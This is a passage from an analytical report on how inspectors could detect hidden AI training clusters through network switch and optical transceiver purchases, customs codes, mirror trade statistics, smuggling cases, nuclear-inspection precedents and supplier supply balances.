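An inference site could therefore work with much less switching equipment. In Nvidia's recommended layout, eight 128-port leaf switches can connect 128 eight-accelerator servers, or 1,024 accelerators, if traffic between accelerators on different switches can cross inside the servers. That is enough for seven of DeepSeek's 144-accelerator groups without any spine switches. The table compares 100,000 accelerators connected this way with the same number on one non-blocking network.

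| 100,000 accelerators, 128-port switches | Switches | Double-port optical modules |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups of up to 1,024, leaf switches only | About 780 | 100,000 |
| One non-blocking network with three layers | About 3,900 | 300,000 |

The first row is a minimum, because even a company that does only inference needs a frontend network and may want fast links between some of its groups of accelerators. DeepSeek reads prompts on one group and writes answers on another, so the first has to pass its intermediate results to the second. Based on the published dimensions of DeepSeek's models, these results come to about 70 kilobytes per token, or 700 megabytes for a prompt of 10,000 tokens. This is a reason to connect groups that work together, but it hardly justifies connecting every accelerator in the building to every other at full speed.

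Cloud companies have other reasons to build the full network. They rent accelerators to customers who train models, and they want to be able to move capacity between uses as demand changes. Suppose every hidden training cluster has a full three-layer network, but so do 60% of honest inference sites of the same size. Finding such a network would then multiply the odds of hidden training by only 1/0.6, or about 1.7, which would raise odds of 1 to 499 to about 1 to 300. A thinner network doesn't rule out training either, because companies that train also economise on the upper layers, as Meta does.

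A network with no upper layers would be more informative, because ordinary large-scale training would be very difficult if groups could exchange data only through a slow frontend. Honest inference companies could reassure inspectors by leaving out spine switches they don't need and letting inspectors confirm that the switches are missing. These companies would lose some flexibility but save money on switches and optics.

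Clouds that run only business software are somewhat easier to distinguish from AI clusters. Their servers have slower connections and no accelerators, but the upper layers of their networks may use the same 400-gigabit and 800-gigabit switches as an AI cluster. Unlike these fast switches, scale-up switches aren't normal in such clouds.

### Supercomputers and telecom operators

Scientific supercomputers need dense networks for the same reason training clusters do. A weather model, for example, divides the atmosphere into blocks and assigns some to each processor. After every time step, the processors have to exchange the conditions at the edges of neighbouring blocks before any of them can continue. Nvidia sells a four-accelerator version of Vera Rubin partly for this kind of simulation. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list weather simulation among the uses of accelerators that they didn't test.

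El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, has about 44,000 accelerators on a fast network. A machine like that could also train AI models, and its owner's purchases would look much the same either way. But there are few such machines, governments usually announce them, and the draft treaty would require their owners to declare them. Secrecy would be odd for a weather-forecasting supercomputer, although a military laboratory might have a more plausible reason for it.

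Telecom operators buy fast switches and large numbers of optical transceivers, but they spread this equipment over many buildings. Much of their traffic travels tens or hundreds of kilometres, which requires coherent modules instead of the shorter-reach ones that clusters mostly use. An order for ten thousand short-reach modules to a single address would therefore be unusual for a telecom operator, unless it was building a data center there. Many operators do run data centers, so inspectors would have to look at the site as well as the buyer's name.

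### Mines that become AI sites

Bitcoin miners own land with large grid connections already in place, which AI companies badly want. In June 2024 Core Scientific, one of the biggest American miners, announced 12-year contracts to host accelerators for the cloud company CoreWeave, with about 200 megawatts of capacity at sites it already owned. It later told investors that the total had grown to about 590 megawatts. CoreWeave itself began by mining Ethereum on graphics cards.

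In November 2025 another miner, IREN, announced a $9.7 billion contract to provide Microsoft with GB300 accelerators on a campus in Childress, Texas, where IREN was already mining bitcoin. The two deals would leave different records. IREN agreed to buy the accelerators itself, through Dell. Core Scientific provides the building, power and cooling, while CoreWeave brings its own computers and network. An inspector who searched only for purchases by miners would miss CoreWeave's switches, even though they were going to a miner's site.

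These conversions weaken the claim that fast switches at a bitcoin mine are close to proof of a hidden cluster. Suppose that 20 of the 137 American mines are converting openly and one more is hiding a cluster. If inspectors know only that a mine has received 800-gigabit switches, the chance that it is hiding the cluster is 1 in 21. But if the agreement requires every AI site to register and the 20 honest owners have done so, only one mine with such switches is missing from the register.

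The switches are therefore suspicious only if the owner still says the site is just a mine. If the owner claims to be converting it to AI, inspectors can test that claim. According to Nvidia's *System Hardware & Components*, a GB300 rack draws up to 142 kilowatts, as much as 39 S21 XP mining machines, and needs liquid cooling. Most conversions therefore involve months of building work, as well as permits and a contract with a customer. Listed companies like Core Scientific and IREN also have to tell their shareholders about deals of this size. Private miners don't, so their orders will be harder to check against public records.

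Sites that mix mining and AI are the hardest to judge, because their owners can explain some fast equipment but perhaps not all of it. Suppose an owner declares 10,000 accelerators on a two-layer network, which needs about 230 switches with 128 ports each. If records show 700, the site has enough switches for about 30,000 accelerators. The owner may have ordered early for the next building, which is common when delivery times are long, so the surplus justifies a visit but is not yet evidence of a violation.

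The table rates how well equipment delivered to a single site fits the activity the owner claims. "Anomalous" means the claimed activity gives the owner no ordinary reason to buy the equipment. "Ambiguous" means the claimed activity would explain the purchase, but hidden training or an undeclared data center would explain it about as well.

| Claimed activity | Hundreds of cheap copper switches | Hundreds of 400G or 800G switches | Thousands of short-reach optical modules | Scale-up switches | Non-blocking network for tens of thousands of accelerators |
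|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin mine | Normal | Anomalous | Anomalous | Anomalous | Anomalous |
| Smelter or electrolysis plant | Normal | Anomalous | Anomalous | Anomalous | Anomalous |
| Telecom operator | Normal | Ambiguous | Ambiguous | Anomalous | Anomalous |
| Cloud, business software only | Normal | Normal | Normal | Anomalous | Anomalous |
| Cloud, inference | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | Ambiguous |
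| Scientific supercomputer | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | Ambiguous |
| Former mine, declared as an AI inference site | Normal | Normal | Normal | Normal | Ambiguous |

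## What customs and procurement records show

Inspectors can compare a delivery with a site's claimed activity only if they know about the delivery. Customs declarations are the obvious source, because so much of this equipment crosses a border between the factory and the site. Investigators have also traced AI hardware through government tenders and criminal cases, but nearly all of what they found was accelerators and servers.

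### From shipment to record

When goods go abroad, the exporter files a declaration with its customs authority and the importer files another at the destination. Each declaration lists the goods, their value, weight and country of origin, and often the number of units. It also names the consignee, the party due to receive the goods, which may be a freight forwarder or a trading company with an address far from where the equipment ends up.

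Both declarations include an HS code, whose first six digits have the same meaning in nearly every country. For a network switch, 85 stands for electrical machinery and 8517 for telephones and other communication equipment. The full six digits, 8517.62, cover machines that receive, convert and transmit voice, images or other data, according to the World Customs Organization's *Système harmonisé*. This group includes most things that connect to a network, so countries add their own digits to subdivide it.

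The United States divides this tariff category into three lines: modems, "switching and routing apparatus" and "other" (U.S. International Trade Commission, 2018). The switching and routing line is broad. U.S. Customs and Border Protection has used it for both a 648-port InfiniBand switch of the kind used in supercomputers (*The tariff classification of a network switching device from China*, 2019) and a Wi-Fi router (*The classification and country of origin of network routers from Taiwan*, 2020).

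*The tariff classification of small form-factor pluggable transceivers from China* (2018), a ruling by the agency, puts optical transceivers on the "other" tariff line. Smartwatches are on the same line, where Base, a site that republishes US rulings, lists decisions on the Apple Watch and Microsoft's fitness band. Base's page for *The tariff classification and country of origin of two cable assemblies* (2024) gives US imports on this line as $9.6 billion a month. At a generic price of $1,000 each, the modules for 100,000 GB300 accelerators would add about 3% to one month's total, or about 0.5% to each month's total if they arrived over six months. The commission chose to measure this line in kilograms, so the public figures don't give the number of modules.

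European codes are no more detailed. The EU has a single eight-digit line for everything in 8517.62, and Britain inherited it. HMRC's *Information for ruling 600010850* (2024) classifies a plug-in fibre-optic module for a network chassis under 8517620000, where the final zeros mean there is no further division. Japan has a separate line for switches and routers in its import schedule but not in its export schedule, according to the Japan Tariff Association. Taiwan's headline export figures are less detailed than any of these. Focus Taiwan's *AI boosts Taiwan's July exports; electronics component sales hit high* reports $31.37 billion for an industry group that includes computers, routers and switches.

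China is the exception, because it has a separate tariff line for transceivers. The tariff database Treayo lists code 85177950 for laser transceiver modules used in optical communication. China also separates Ethernet switches from other network equipment, and has a special line for switches that combine the power of high-performance computers. According to the freight directory JCtrans, that line covers switches with a custom communication protocol and links faster than 2 GB/s in one direction. A 400-gigabit port is 25 times faster than that, but the usual AI switches run standard Ethernet rather than a custom protocol, so they would presumably go on the Ethernet line. HTSHub lists a matching line for network cards.

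| | Switches | Optical transceivers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8517.62.0020, shared with home routers | 8517.62.0090, shared with smartwatches |
| EU and Britain | 8517.62.00, shared with all similar equipment | 8517.62.00, shared with all similar equipment |
| China | Separate lines for Ethernet switches and special supercomputer switches | 8517.79.50, a line of their own |

None of these lines separates an 800-gigabit transceiver from a slow one for an office network.

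### Adding a better code

Governments could add that distinction. US trade negotiators requested the country's tariff line for switches on 13 September 2018, for a round of tariffs on Chinese goods, and it took effect 11 days later.

International codes change much more slowly. According to Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the Harmonized System and the upcoming HS 2028 changes*, the latest review ran from July 2019 to June 2025. But it showed that governments will change codes to fit a treaty. The World Customs Organization's *HS 2028 Amendments* describes new codes for plastic waste that match the categories of the Basel Convention, which controls trade in hazardous waste. Parties to an AI agreement wouldn't have to wait for the next review, since they could agree on wording for fast transceivers and each add it as a national line.

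However, if a line covered only the newest switches, the government might have to keep its figures confidential. Before creating the switch line, the US committee in charge checked that there was enough trade and "no disclosure concerns", and a very narrow line might fail that check. If only two or three companies import a product, each can use the published monthly total to estimate roughly what the others bought.

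### Who can see what

Governments publish customs figures as totals by product, month and partner country, without buyers' names. China's export figures for transceivers could show a jump in shipments to Malaysia, for example, but not whether the modules went to one building or fifty.

Shipment-level records contain much more detail. JCtrans lists what an exporter or importer must declare for China's special switches, including the purpose, the type of network, the brand and the model number. A model number would resolve much of the uncertainty about how many accelerators a batch of equipment could connect. These entries are visible to Chinese customs officials but not to the public, and most other governments also keep declarations confidential.

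The main exception is sea freight to the United States. The US customs agency releases ships' cargo manifests, which normally name the shipper and the consignee, and firms such as Panjiva and ImportGenius sell searchable copies. Importers can ask the agency to withhold their names. The public manifests also leave out air freight, which suits transceivers because they are light and expensive. Data firms also sell shipment-level records from several countries in Asia and Latin America, but coverage is uneven.

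A foreign government checking on a rival would therefore have the rival's public totals, the declarations filed by its own importers and exporters, and whatever its allies shared. An agreement could give inspectors access to the rest, but they would depend on the rival's customs service to hand over complete files.

### Comparing both sides of a trade

Every legal export should appear in both the exporting and the importing country's trade figures. Comparing the two is called mirror statistics. It is useful against a government that breaks an agreement, because that government can alter its own import figures but not the export figures of the countries that supply it.

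Economists have used this method to find tax evasion. Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei (2004) compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product. The gap was about 3% larger for each additional percentage point of tax on a product. They also found signs that importers were declaring highly taxed goods as similar goods with lower taxes.

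China and the United States classify transceivers under different six-digit codes. China puts them in 8517.79, the code for parts, while the United States puts them in 8517.62 with complete machines. An analyst who compared the two countries' records code by code would find unmatched Chinese exports under the first code and unmatched US imports under the second, even if all the trade were legal. Combining the codes would remove this error, but the United Nations trade database, the usual source for mirror statistics, stops at six digits, so the combined figure would also include a lot of other equipment.

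Countries also disagree about where a module comes from. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The country of origin of Octal Small Form Factor Pluggable transceiver modules* (2026) covers a set of 800G and 1.6T modules. A factory in Malaysia mounts about 560 components on a circuit board, a factory in China attaches the optics, and the board returns to Malaysia for final assembly. The agency ruled that the module is Malaysian because the board gives it its character. A version with an American-made board counts as American, even though workers in China attach the lasers. But China has exported a nearly finished transceiver to Malaysia, and Malaysia has exported a finished one to the United States, so adding up both countries' exports could count the same module twice.

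More ordinary differences add to the gap. Many countries include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not of exports, and goods that leave in December may arrive in January. The exporter's records may also list the wrong final destination for goods that pass through a trading hub. Together these errors make mirror statistics too imprecise for a supply balance, but the statistics could still reveal a large, lasting gap for a single country.

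### Price and weight

Price per kilogram can help distinguish fast transceivers from slow ones, because fast ones cost far more at a similar weight. *十五五”科技基建浪潮下的光模块行业研究* (王, 2025) reports that from the start of 2024 to October 2025, China exported an average of more than 280,000 kilograms of transceivers a month, worth more than $400 million a month, or about $1,400 per kilogram.

If a 1.6T module weighs 100 grams and costs $1,000, its price is $10,000 per kilogram. A customs officer who could see individual declarations could easily use that figure to tell a crate of these from a crate of older modules, even if both had the same description. A big enough order can also show up in the public totals. The 300,000 modules for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would weigh 30 tonnes and cost $300 million. If they all left China in one average month, they would add only 11% to that month's export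 weight but 75% to its value, raising the average price per kilogram by nearly 60%.

Xinhua's *From optical modules to chips* (2026) cites customs data showing that the average export price of optical modules rose 23% in the year to March 2026. Sellers may have raised their prices, or customers may have moved to faster modules, and the data can't separate the two. The increase doesn't necessarily point to hidden clusters, because buyers around the world were also driving up the price by ordering fast modules for publicly announced data centers.

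The value of exports can be a misleading measure of construction when the quantity is unknown. In Xinhua's figures for the same year, the value of fibre and cable exports rose 263.8%, but the average price rose 204.3%, so the quantity grew by only about 20% (3.638/3.043).

### What machine learning has found

Trade databases are too large to search by hand, so some researchers have tried to automate the search for illicit goods. In *Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data*, Bin Ramli (2025) used a program to screen 100,000 trade records of ozone-depleting chemicals and related products. The program calculated a normal range of prices per kilogram for each HS code and flagged records far outside it. It also searched for vague descriptions such as "mixtures". It found 1,351 unusual prices, excluded those for quantities under a kilogram, and marked the remaining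 1,288 for review by customs officers.

The study has no inspection results or confirmed smuggling cases to compare with its flags, so it can't give a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. In a further test, high value and vague wording were the best predictors of a high risk score, but the score was itself built from signs of this kind. The records also came from the United Nations database, which publishes totals between countries, so there is no individual shipment to inspect when a price looks odd. The odd price may come from a clerical error or an unusual mix of goods.

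Lawful stockpiling is another difficulty. The study's clearest success was detecting a burst of very large trades in early 2021, when a new American law on refrigerant chemicals was coming into force and importers had an obvious lawful reason to stock up. New export controls or tariffs would probably cause the same kind of burst in purchases of networking equipment.

A companion study by the same researcher, *Pattern Recognition of Illicit E-Waste Misclassification in Global Trade Data* (2025), looks for electronic waste that exporters have declared as usable goods. It trains a model on known scrap and on finished products such as integrated circuits, then scores other products by how closely their prices and volumes resemble those of scrap. The model flagged electric generators as similar to scrap. These scores are a reasonable way to choose which shipments to open. However, the study's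 100% accuracy measures how well a second model reproduced groups that the first stage had created from the same data, not whether any of the goods were waste.

Customs agencies could do better by using results from their own past inspections, which show which shipments were fraudulent. Nobody has a comparable collection of confirmed hidden AI clusters from which a model could learn. The nearest substitute would be data on purchases for declared clusters, but the owner of a hidden cluster has good reason to buy differently.

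Screening also depends on what the importer declares. A false description or value can make a suspicious shipment look ordinary, and a large mixed order can hide the few items that matter. Someone who knows roughly what a program looks for may also make harmless shipments look odd to create confusion. Opening randomly chosen shipments helps against both problems, because the choice doesn't depend on the paperwork.

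### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good screening program would produce mostly false alarms, because hidden clusters are rare. Suppose that 1,000 honest companies import fast switches and transceivers, and one more company imports them for a hidden cluster. A program flags the guilty company with 90% probability and each honest one with 5% probability. On average it will flag 0.9 guilty companies and 50 honest ones, so the chance that any one flag is right is

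0.9/(0.9 + 50) = 1.8%.

An accusation on that basis would be wrong 98 times out of 100. But the program would be quite good for choosing where to look, since inspectors would visit about 51 companies instead of 1,001 and still have a 90% chance of finding the cluster.

Flags are right much more often if inspectors can first rule out most of the honest companies. Suppose 950 of them have declared their sites and let inspectors count the equipment. The program then has to screen only 50 honest companies and the guilty one, and a flag is right about 26% of the time. A second test, such as a check of the site's cooling or night-time power use, would help about as much. If it had the same error rates as the first test and its errors were independent, a company that failed both would be guilty about 24% of the time without the declarations and about 87% of the time with them.

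Requiring both tests to flag the cluster reduces the chance of catching it from 90% to 81%, and even 90% is a high estimate for a buyer who is trying to look normal. Wasil and colleagues suggest checking customs data against financial transactions, which would help most when the bank records came from people who had no part in the shipment.

### How investigators have traced AI hardware

The best evidence on smuggled accelerators comes from prosecutors and journalists rather than trade statistics. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects the known allegations, which cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90% of that total.

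In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a company that passed them on to China. In the indictment, they specifically allege that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. Prosecutors also argue that the intermediary had far too little space to store or use everything it ordered. Comparing a single buyer's orders with its capacity in this way gives a rough supply balance, even if investigators don't know where the goods went.

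The other case, which concerns the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed, is the closest anyone has come to the check inspectors would carry out. Reporters found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia had counted equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at the company's sites, which left about 50,000 unexplained. The missing equipment could have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of it reached China. Still, comparing import records with an on-site count can reveal a specific discrepancy for a company to explain.

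Evidence of smaller cases has come from plea deals, interviews and online adverts. In 2024, American reporters found between 70 and 100 sellers of restricted chips in China, and one described typical orders of 200 to 300 chips. Shipments of that size would be too small to notice in any national total. Epoch AI assumes that between 10% and 80% of diverted computing power has been detected, with a central guess of about 25%. That guess draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured the rate for chips.

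Tender documents name the buyer, the product and the stated purpose. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. The stated purposes included a communications platform, and a tender still open at the time was for remote control of a container terminal. Sellers often included the restricted chips in large orders with many other products. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia's products handled many of the deals.

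Fifty-six chips is a tiny number compared with Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents. Because public institutions have to publish tenders and private companies don't, this method is far better at finding a university laboratory than a large commercial cluster. A secret government project wouldn't publish its tenders either.

Networking equipment is almost absent from this evidence. The only example is Peking University's InfiniBand switch, which came in a single lot with Dell storage and a Huawei server. It has enough ports for eight ordinary H100 servers. None of the cases in Epoch AI's tables uses switches, transceivers or cables as evidence.

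This may be partly because investigators weren't looking for them, since American export controls and the prosecutors who enforce them concentrate on chips. Buyers in China may also not have needed to import them. The roughly 80,000 accelerators in the Supermicro case would need about 160,000 double-port modules in a two-layer network, and a buyer in China could get those from Chinese factories. Customs data on networking equipment are therefore likely to be weakest in the country where most of the known smuggling ends. They should be much more informative about countries that import nearly all of their transceivers.

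### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear inspectors have used trade records for decades. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that most countries have accepted, governments report exports of specialised nuclear equipment to the International Atomic Energy Agency, including where the buyer intends to use it. If the agency asks, the importing country must confirm the delivery. As with mirror statistics, the agency can compare the two countries' records, but these also identify the buyer and the site. An AI agreement could apply the same system to switches. The nuclear reporting rules don't cover most dual-use goods, which have both nuclear and ordinary uses. For those, the agency relies on public trade data and on what governments and companies volunteer.

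Dual-use purchases have helped expose a secret programme before. In 1978 a British subsidiary of the American company Emerson Electric supplied Pakistan with high-frequency inverters, which control the speed of electric motors. The order was reportedly for a textile mill. Frank Allaun, a member of Parliament, asked ministers about it, pointing out that Britain used the same kind of equipment to enrich uranium. The inverters became one of the first public clues to Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Textile mills also have motors, just as factories have network switches, so a customs code alone would not have been enough without someone who recognised the exact type of equipment.

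The Iraqi aluminium tubes are the best-known failure. In 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy up to 60,000 tubes made of a high-strength alloy. The CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed. The tubes were 81 millimetres across and 900 millimetres long, the same size as the tubes in an artillery rocket Iraq already made, and their walls were about three times too thick for a good centrifuge.

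Supporters of the centrifuge theory replied that the specifications were too strict and the price too high for rockets. The US government used the tubes as evidence in its case for war. Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told the Security Council in March 2003 that his inspectors had found no sign of any use except rockets. American investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion also concluded that the tubes were probably for rockets.

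Trade monitoring had correctly identified a real order for tubes that international rules restricted. But the analysts underestimated how likely an innocent buyer was to place the same order. They treated an unusual price and strict specifications as signs of a weapon, much as a screening program would, and gave too little weight to the engineers who knew both products. An inspector could make the same mistake after finding 800-gigabit switches at a site whose operator claims to do only inference.

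The International Atomic Energy Agency set up a unit to study nuclear trade after the discovery in 2003 and 2004 that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had been selling centrifuge technology to other countries. It also began asking companies, through their governments, to report suspicious enquiries. Customs records begin only when something ships, but manufacturers also know about orders they refused and customers who wouldn't say where the equipment was going.

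## What manufacturers' and suppliers' figures show

A cluster built in China from Chinese parts may not appear in customs records, because the parts don't cross a border. The manufacturers still know what they shipped and who paid for it, but outsiders have to rely mostly on annual reports and on market analysts' estimates for investors.

### From laser to switch

The lasers in optical transceivers are made from wafers of indium phosphide, a crystal that can turn electric current into light. There are two main types. An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) has a built-in shutter that encodes data in its beam. A continuous-wave laser gives a steady beam, and a separate silicon chip encodes the data. An 800G module typically needs eight EMLs, or as few as two continuous-wave lasers.

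Chinese module makers buy many of their lasers from Lumentum and Coherent in the United States and Mitsubishi Electric in Japan, according to Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026). Chinese laser makers had 16% of the world's capacity for these two products in 2025, and TrendForce forecasts in *China Accounts for 56% of Global Optical Module Manufacturing* (2026) that their share will reach 28% by 2028. Most modules also need a signal processor, and Counterpoint Research describes two American companies, Broadcom and Marvell, as a duopoly in these chips.

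Chinese firms are strongest in assembling and testing the finished modules. They hold seven of the top ten places and more than 60% of the market, according to figures from the research firm LightCounting cited by Xinhua. Counterpoint Research estimates that the largest, Zhongji Innolight, had about 27% of data-center transceiver revenue in 2025, followed by Coherent with 17%. The market analysts Cignal AI (2026) put Innolight's share at 34% in the first quarter of 2026, up from 25% a year earlier, with the Chinese company Eoptolink second at about 14%.

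Broadcom, Nvidia and Marvell are the main sellers of chips for fast switches, while Huawei designs its own. The switch makers that the research firm Dell'Oro expects to gain most from AI include two Chinese companies, Huawei and H3C, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained*. Market shares for switches are harder to get without paying. SemiAnalysis' *AI Networking Model* breaks down switch sales by vendor and customer, but only for subscribers.

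| Step | Leading firms | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Lasers | Lumentum, Coherent, Mitsubishi Electric | Chinese makers 16% of capacity (2025) |
| Signal processors | Broadcom, Marvell | Nearly all between the two |
| Transceiver modules | Innolight, Coherent, Eoptolink | Innolight 27%, Coherent 17% (2025); all Chinese firms about 60% |
| Switch chips | Broadcom, Nvidia, Marvell, Huawei | For subscribers only |
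| Complete switches | Nvidia, Arista, Cisco, Celestica, Accton, Huawei, H3C | For subscribers only |

The case for network records depends on the parts coming from only a few firms. That is largely true of signal processors and the best lasers but less true of modules, for which SemiAnalysis names 13 suppliers. According to IEEE ComSoc, LightCounting reported in August 2026 that shortages were also forcing cloud companies to go from two or three suppliers to between five and seven.

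Even so, a small supplier would find a large order hard to overlook. The modules for 100,000 GB300 accelerators would cost about $300 million at generic prices. By Cignal AI's figures, that equals 12% of Innolight's sales in the first quarter of 2026 and 27% of Eoptolink's. The American company Applied Optoelectronics sold $81 million of these products in the quarter, so the order would equal nearly a year of its sales at that rate.

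### Sales inside China

Innolight earned 90% of its 2025 revenue outside China, according to The Wire China (2026), citing the company's annual report. In 2024, the share was 87% for Innolight and 78% for Eoptolink, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026). Innolight's customers in China include Huawei and Alibaba.

If Innolight's domestic share was still about a tenth in early 2026, it was selling about $260 million worth of modules a quarter in China, or a little over $1 billion a year. A $300 million order would be more than a quarter of that annual total. But a new Alibaba data center could produce the same increase, and a reader of the annual report couldn't tell which buyer was responsible, because Chinese listed companies usually state how much their five largest customers bought without naming them.

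The speed of the modules is another clue. According to Counterpoint Research, American export controls have kept Chinese cloud companies to less dense clusters with 100G and 400G modules. Foreign buyers account for more than 90% of the revenue that leading Chinese makers earn from 800G and 1.6T modules, so a Chinese order for 300,000 of these faster modules would be unusual. But a cluster of Huawei's CloudMatrix pods wouldn't need them, because the pods use 400G modules, which would be much harder to distinguish from the purchases of ordinary Chinese cloud companies.

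Foreign analysts concentrate on the exporters. TrendForce estimates that Chinese firms will have 56% of the world's module manufacturing capacity in 2026, including 46% held by exporters to North America such as Innolight and Eoptolink. The other 10% presumably belongs to firms that sell mostly in China. TrendForce expects new Chinese suppliers to sell mostly in China too, because American policy is making it harder for them to export.

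### What imported components reveal

The American and Japanese component makers know how much they sell to each Chinese customer. Their governments could add up the signal processors and lasers that went to China, subtract those that were exported in modules, and estimate how many modules stayed in China.

China exports most of the modules it makes, so the number that stay in the country is hard to estimate. TrendForce expects world shipments of 800G and faster modules to reach nearly 63 million in 2026, according to DQIndia's *AI data centers ignite laser shortage wave*. If those shipments followed TrendForce's capacity figures, Chinese firms would make about 35 million modules and the exporters would account for 29 million of them, leaving 6 million for use in China. The 6 million is probably too high, given how few fast modules Chinese clouds buy. But an error of 5% in the 35 million would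 be almost 1.8 million modules, six times as many as a cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs.

Chinese laser makers could also supply a hidden cluster on their own. Their 16% of the world's laser capacity would be enough for about 10 million of those 63 million modules if all modules used the same lasers. Cignal AI says that most high-end lasers come from outside China, so the true number is lower, but the cluster would need only 3% of the 10 million. The signal processor isn't a bottleneck either, because the linear modules in Huawei's CloudMatrix don't use one.

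Imported components are more useful as a source of tips. Demand for fast data-center optics exceeds supply by roughly 30%, according to IEEE ComSoc, so laser makers are choosing whom to supply and presumably know their customers well. An unfamiliar company seeking hundreds of thousands of lasers would attract questions. But a government that pressed the laser makers for data would have to consider China's response, because China controls much of the supply of indium phosphide wafers and of optical isolators, small parts that stop light from reflecting back into the laser.

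### A balance for the whole world

Inspectors could skip the components and count finished modules. For a given year, the supply balance is

unexplained remainder = modules shipped − modules installed at known sites − replacements − growth in stocks.

Stocks include all modules in the warehouses of manufacturers, distributors and data center owners. When modules are scarce, owners order early, so stocks can grow quickly even if there is no hidden cluster.

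SemiAnalysis already makes a similar comparison to forecast sales. Its analysts count the switches, modules and cables in each large buyer's clusters, then reconcile the sum with the total that suppliers ship. For a forecast, they have little reason to preserve a discrepancy once they find an assumption that removes it, but an inspector would want to investigate the discrepancy before accepting that assumption.

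The remainder would be tiny on a world scale, because a cluster of 100,000 H100s on a three-layer network needs 300,000 modules, about 0.5% of the 63 million. Some individual data centers need millions of transceivers, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Microsoft presses Trump to scuttle ban on Chinese data centre tech* (2026).

Forecasts differ by much more than 300,000 modules. For 2025, TrendForce expected 24 million modules of 800G or faster, while Cignal AI (2026) expected just over 20 million 800G Ethernet modules. Cignal AI counts 1.6T modules separately, which explains some of the difference, but even half the difference would equip six hidden clusters. The gap is wider with 400G modules included, as TrendForce's *Optical Transceiver Shipments Projected to Grow by 56.5% in 2025* (2025) forecast 31.9 million and Cignal AI's later figure was 42 million. That difference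 would equip more than 30 clusters, although TrendForce made its forecast in February 2025 and couldn't have known about orders placed later that year.

A single firm's forecasts can change just as much. Lightwave's *AI-driven datacenter and transport builds drove optical component revenue to almost $25B* reports that Cignal AI at first expected more than 5 million 1.6T modules to ship in 2026. By June 2026, Cignal AI expected more than 10 million, according to its *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026).

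Manufacturers' sales records would be far more accurate than these forecasts, but companies mostly publish revenue. Estimating the number of modules sold from revenue requires a price. Cignal AI's figures for the first quarter of 2026, $7.7 billion and almost 20 million modules, imply an average price of about $390, while a generic 1.6T module costs about $1,000. Innolight's $2.6 billion in revenue could therefore represent 2.6 million 1.6T modules or nearly 7 million modules at the average price.

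The number of optical modules at known sites is easier to estimate when the network's design is public. TrendForce expects Google's 2026 shipments of nearly 4 million TPUs to require more than 6 million modules of 800G or faster. That is about 1.5 per TPU, which matches the ratio calculated from the layout of Google's pods.

The other 57 million modules are harder to interpret. At three per accelerator, they would serve 19 million accelerators, nearly as many as the 20.2 million counted worldwide. But a GB300 has 800-gigabit links, twice as fast as an H100's, so it needs six 800G modules on a three-layer network instead of three. At six each, they would serve only 9.5 million. Some modules also go into frontend networks and clouds without accelerators. Small errors in these assumptions could raise or lower an analyst's estimate by a million accelerators.

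### A balance for one country

The same calculation works much better for a small country that makes no modules. Deutsche Telekom has a site in Germany with 10,000 Nvidia accelerators and is considering another 20,000, according to IEEE ComSoc. In a hypothetical smaller country, declared sites add 30,000 accelerators in one year, which takes about 90,000 modules, while someone also builds a hidden cluster of 100,000 accelerators. The table compares this country with the world. The table's figure of 63 million is TrendForce's forecast, and the other inputs are illustrative.

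| | World | One importing country |
|---|---|---|
| Modules shipped or imported | 63,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Installed at known sites | 58,000,000 | 90,000 |
| Replacements | 3,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Growth in stocks | 1,700,000 | 5,000 |
| Unexplained remainder | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Range if every input may be 5% wrong | −6.0 million to 6.6 million | 275,000 to 325,000 |

The errors in the world balance are about 20 times as large as the cluster, while those in the country's balance are a twelfth of the cluster's size. Three-quarters of all the modules the country imports are unexplained, a gap that inspectors could notice without much statistical skill.

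A national balance might also detect clusters too small for satellites to find reliably. Without any hidden cluster, the country would import 100,000 modules, and errors of 5% could produce a false surplus of at most 10,000. A bigger surplus would be worth investigating. Ten thousand modules can connect about 3,300 H100s on a three-layer network or 5,000 on a two-layer one.

Customs codes rarely separate fast modules from slow ones, so inspectors would need the individual import declarations. They would also have to subtract re-exported modules, which could be the majority in a trading hub, and add modules that arrive already installed in switches or servers.

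A balance for China would require its manufacturers to disclose their sales records, because import records don't cover domestic sales. But if a Chinese company built a hidden cluster in a country that imports all its modules, the exporter and the importer would each have a record of the shipments.

### The accelerator tally

Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million accelerators to an owner. The other 4.5 million would be enough for many hidden clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten report that 1.12 million of these are attributed to China and 3.36 million to other owners, a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown ones.

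Epoch AI assigned the 15.7 million using estimates, not by tracking individual chips. Its *AI Chip Owners* explains that researchers estimated total sales, mainly from vendors' revenue, and divided them among customers using company disclosures, media reports and analysts' estimates. Vendors book revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers, so a chip can enter the tally weeks or months before anyone switches it on.

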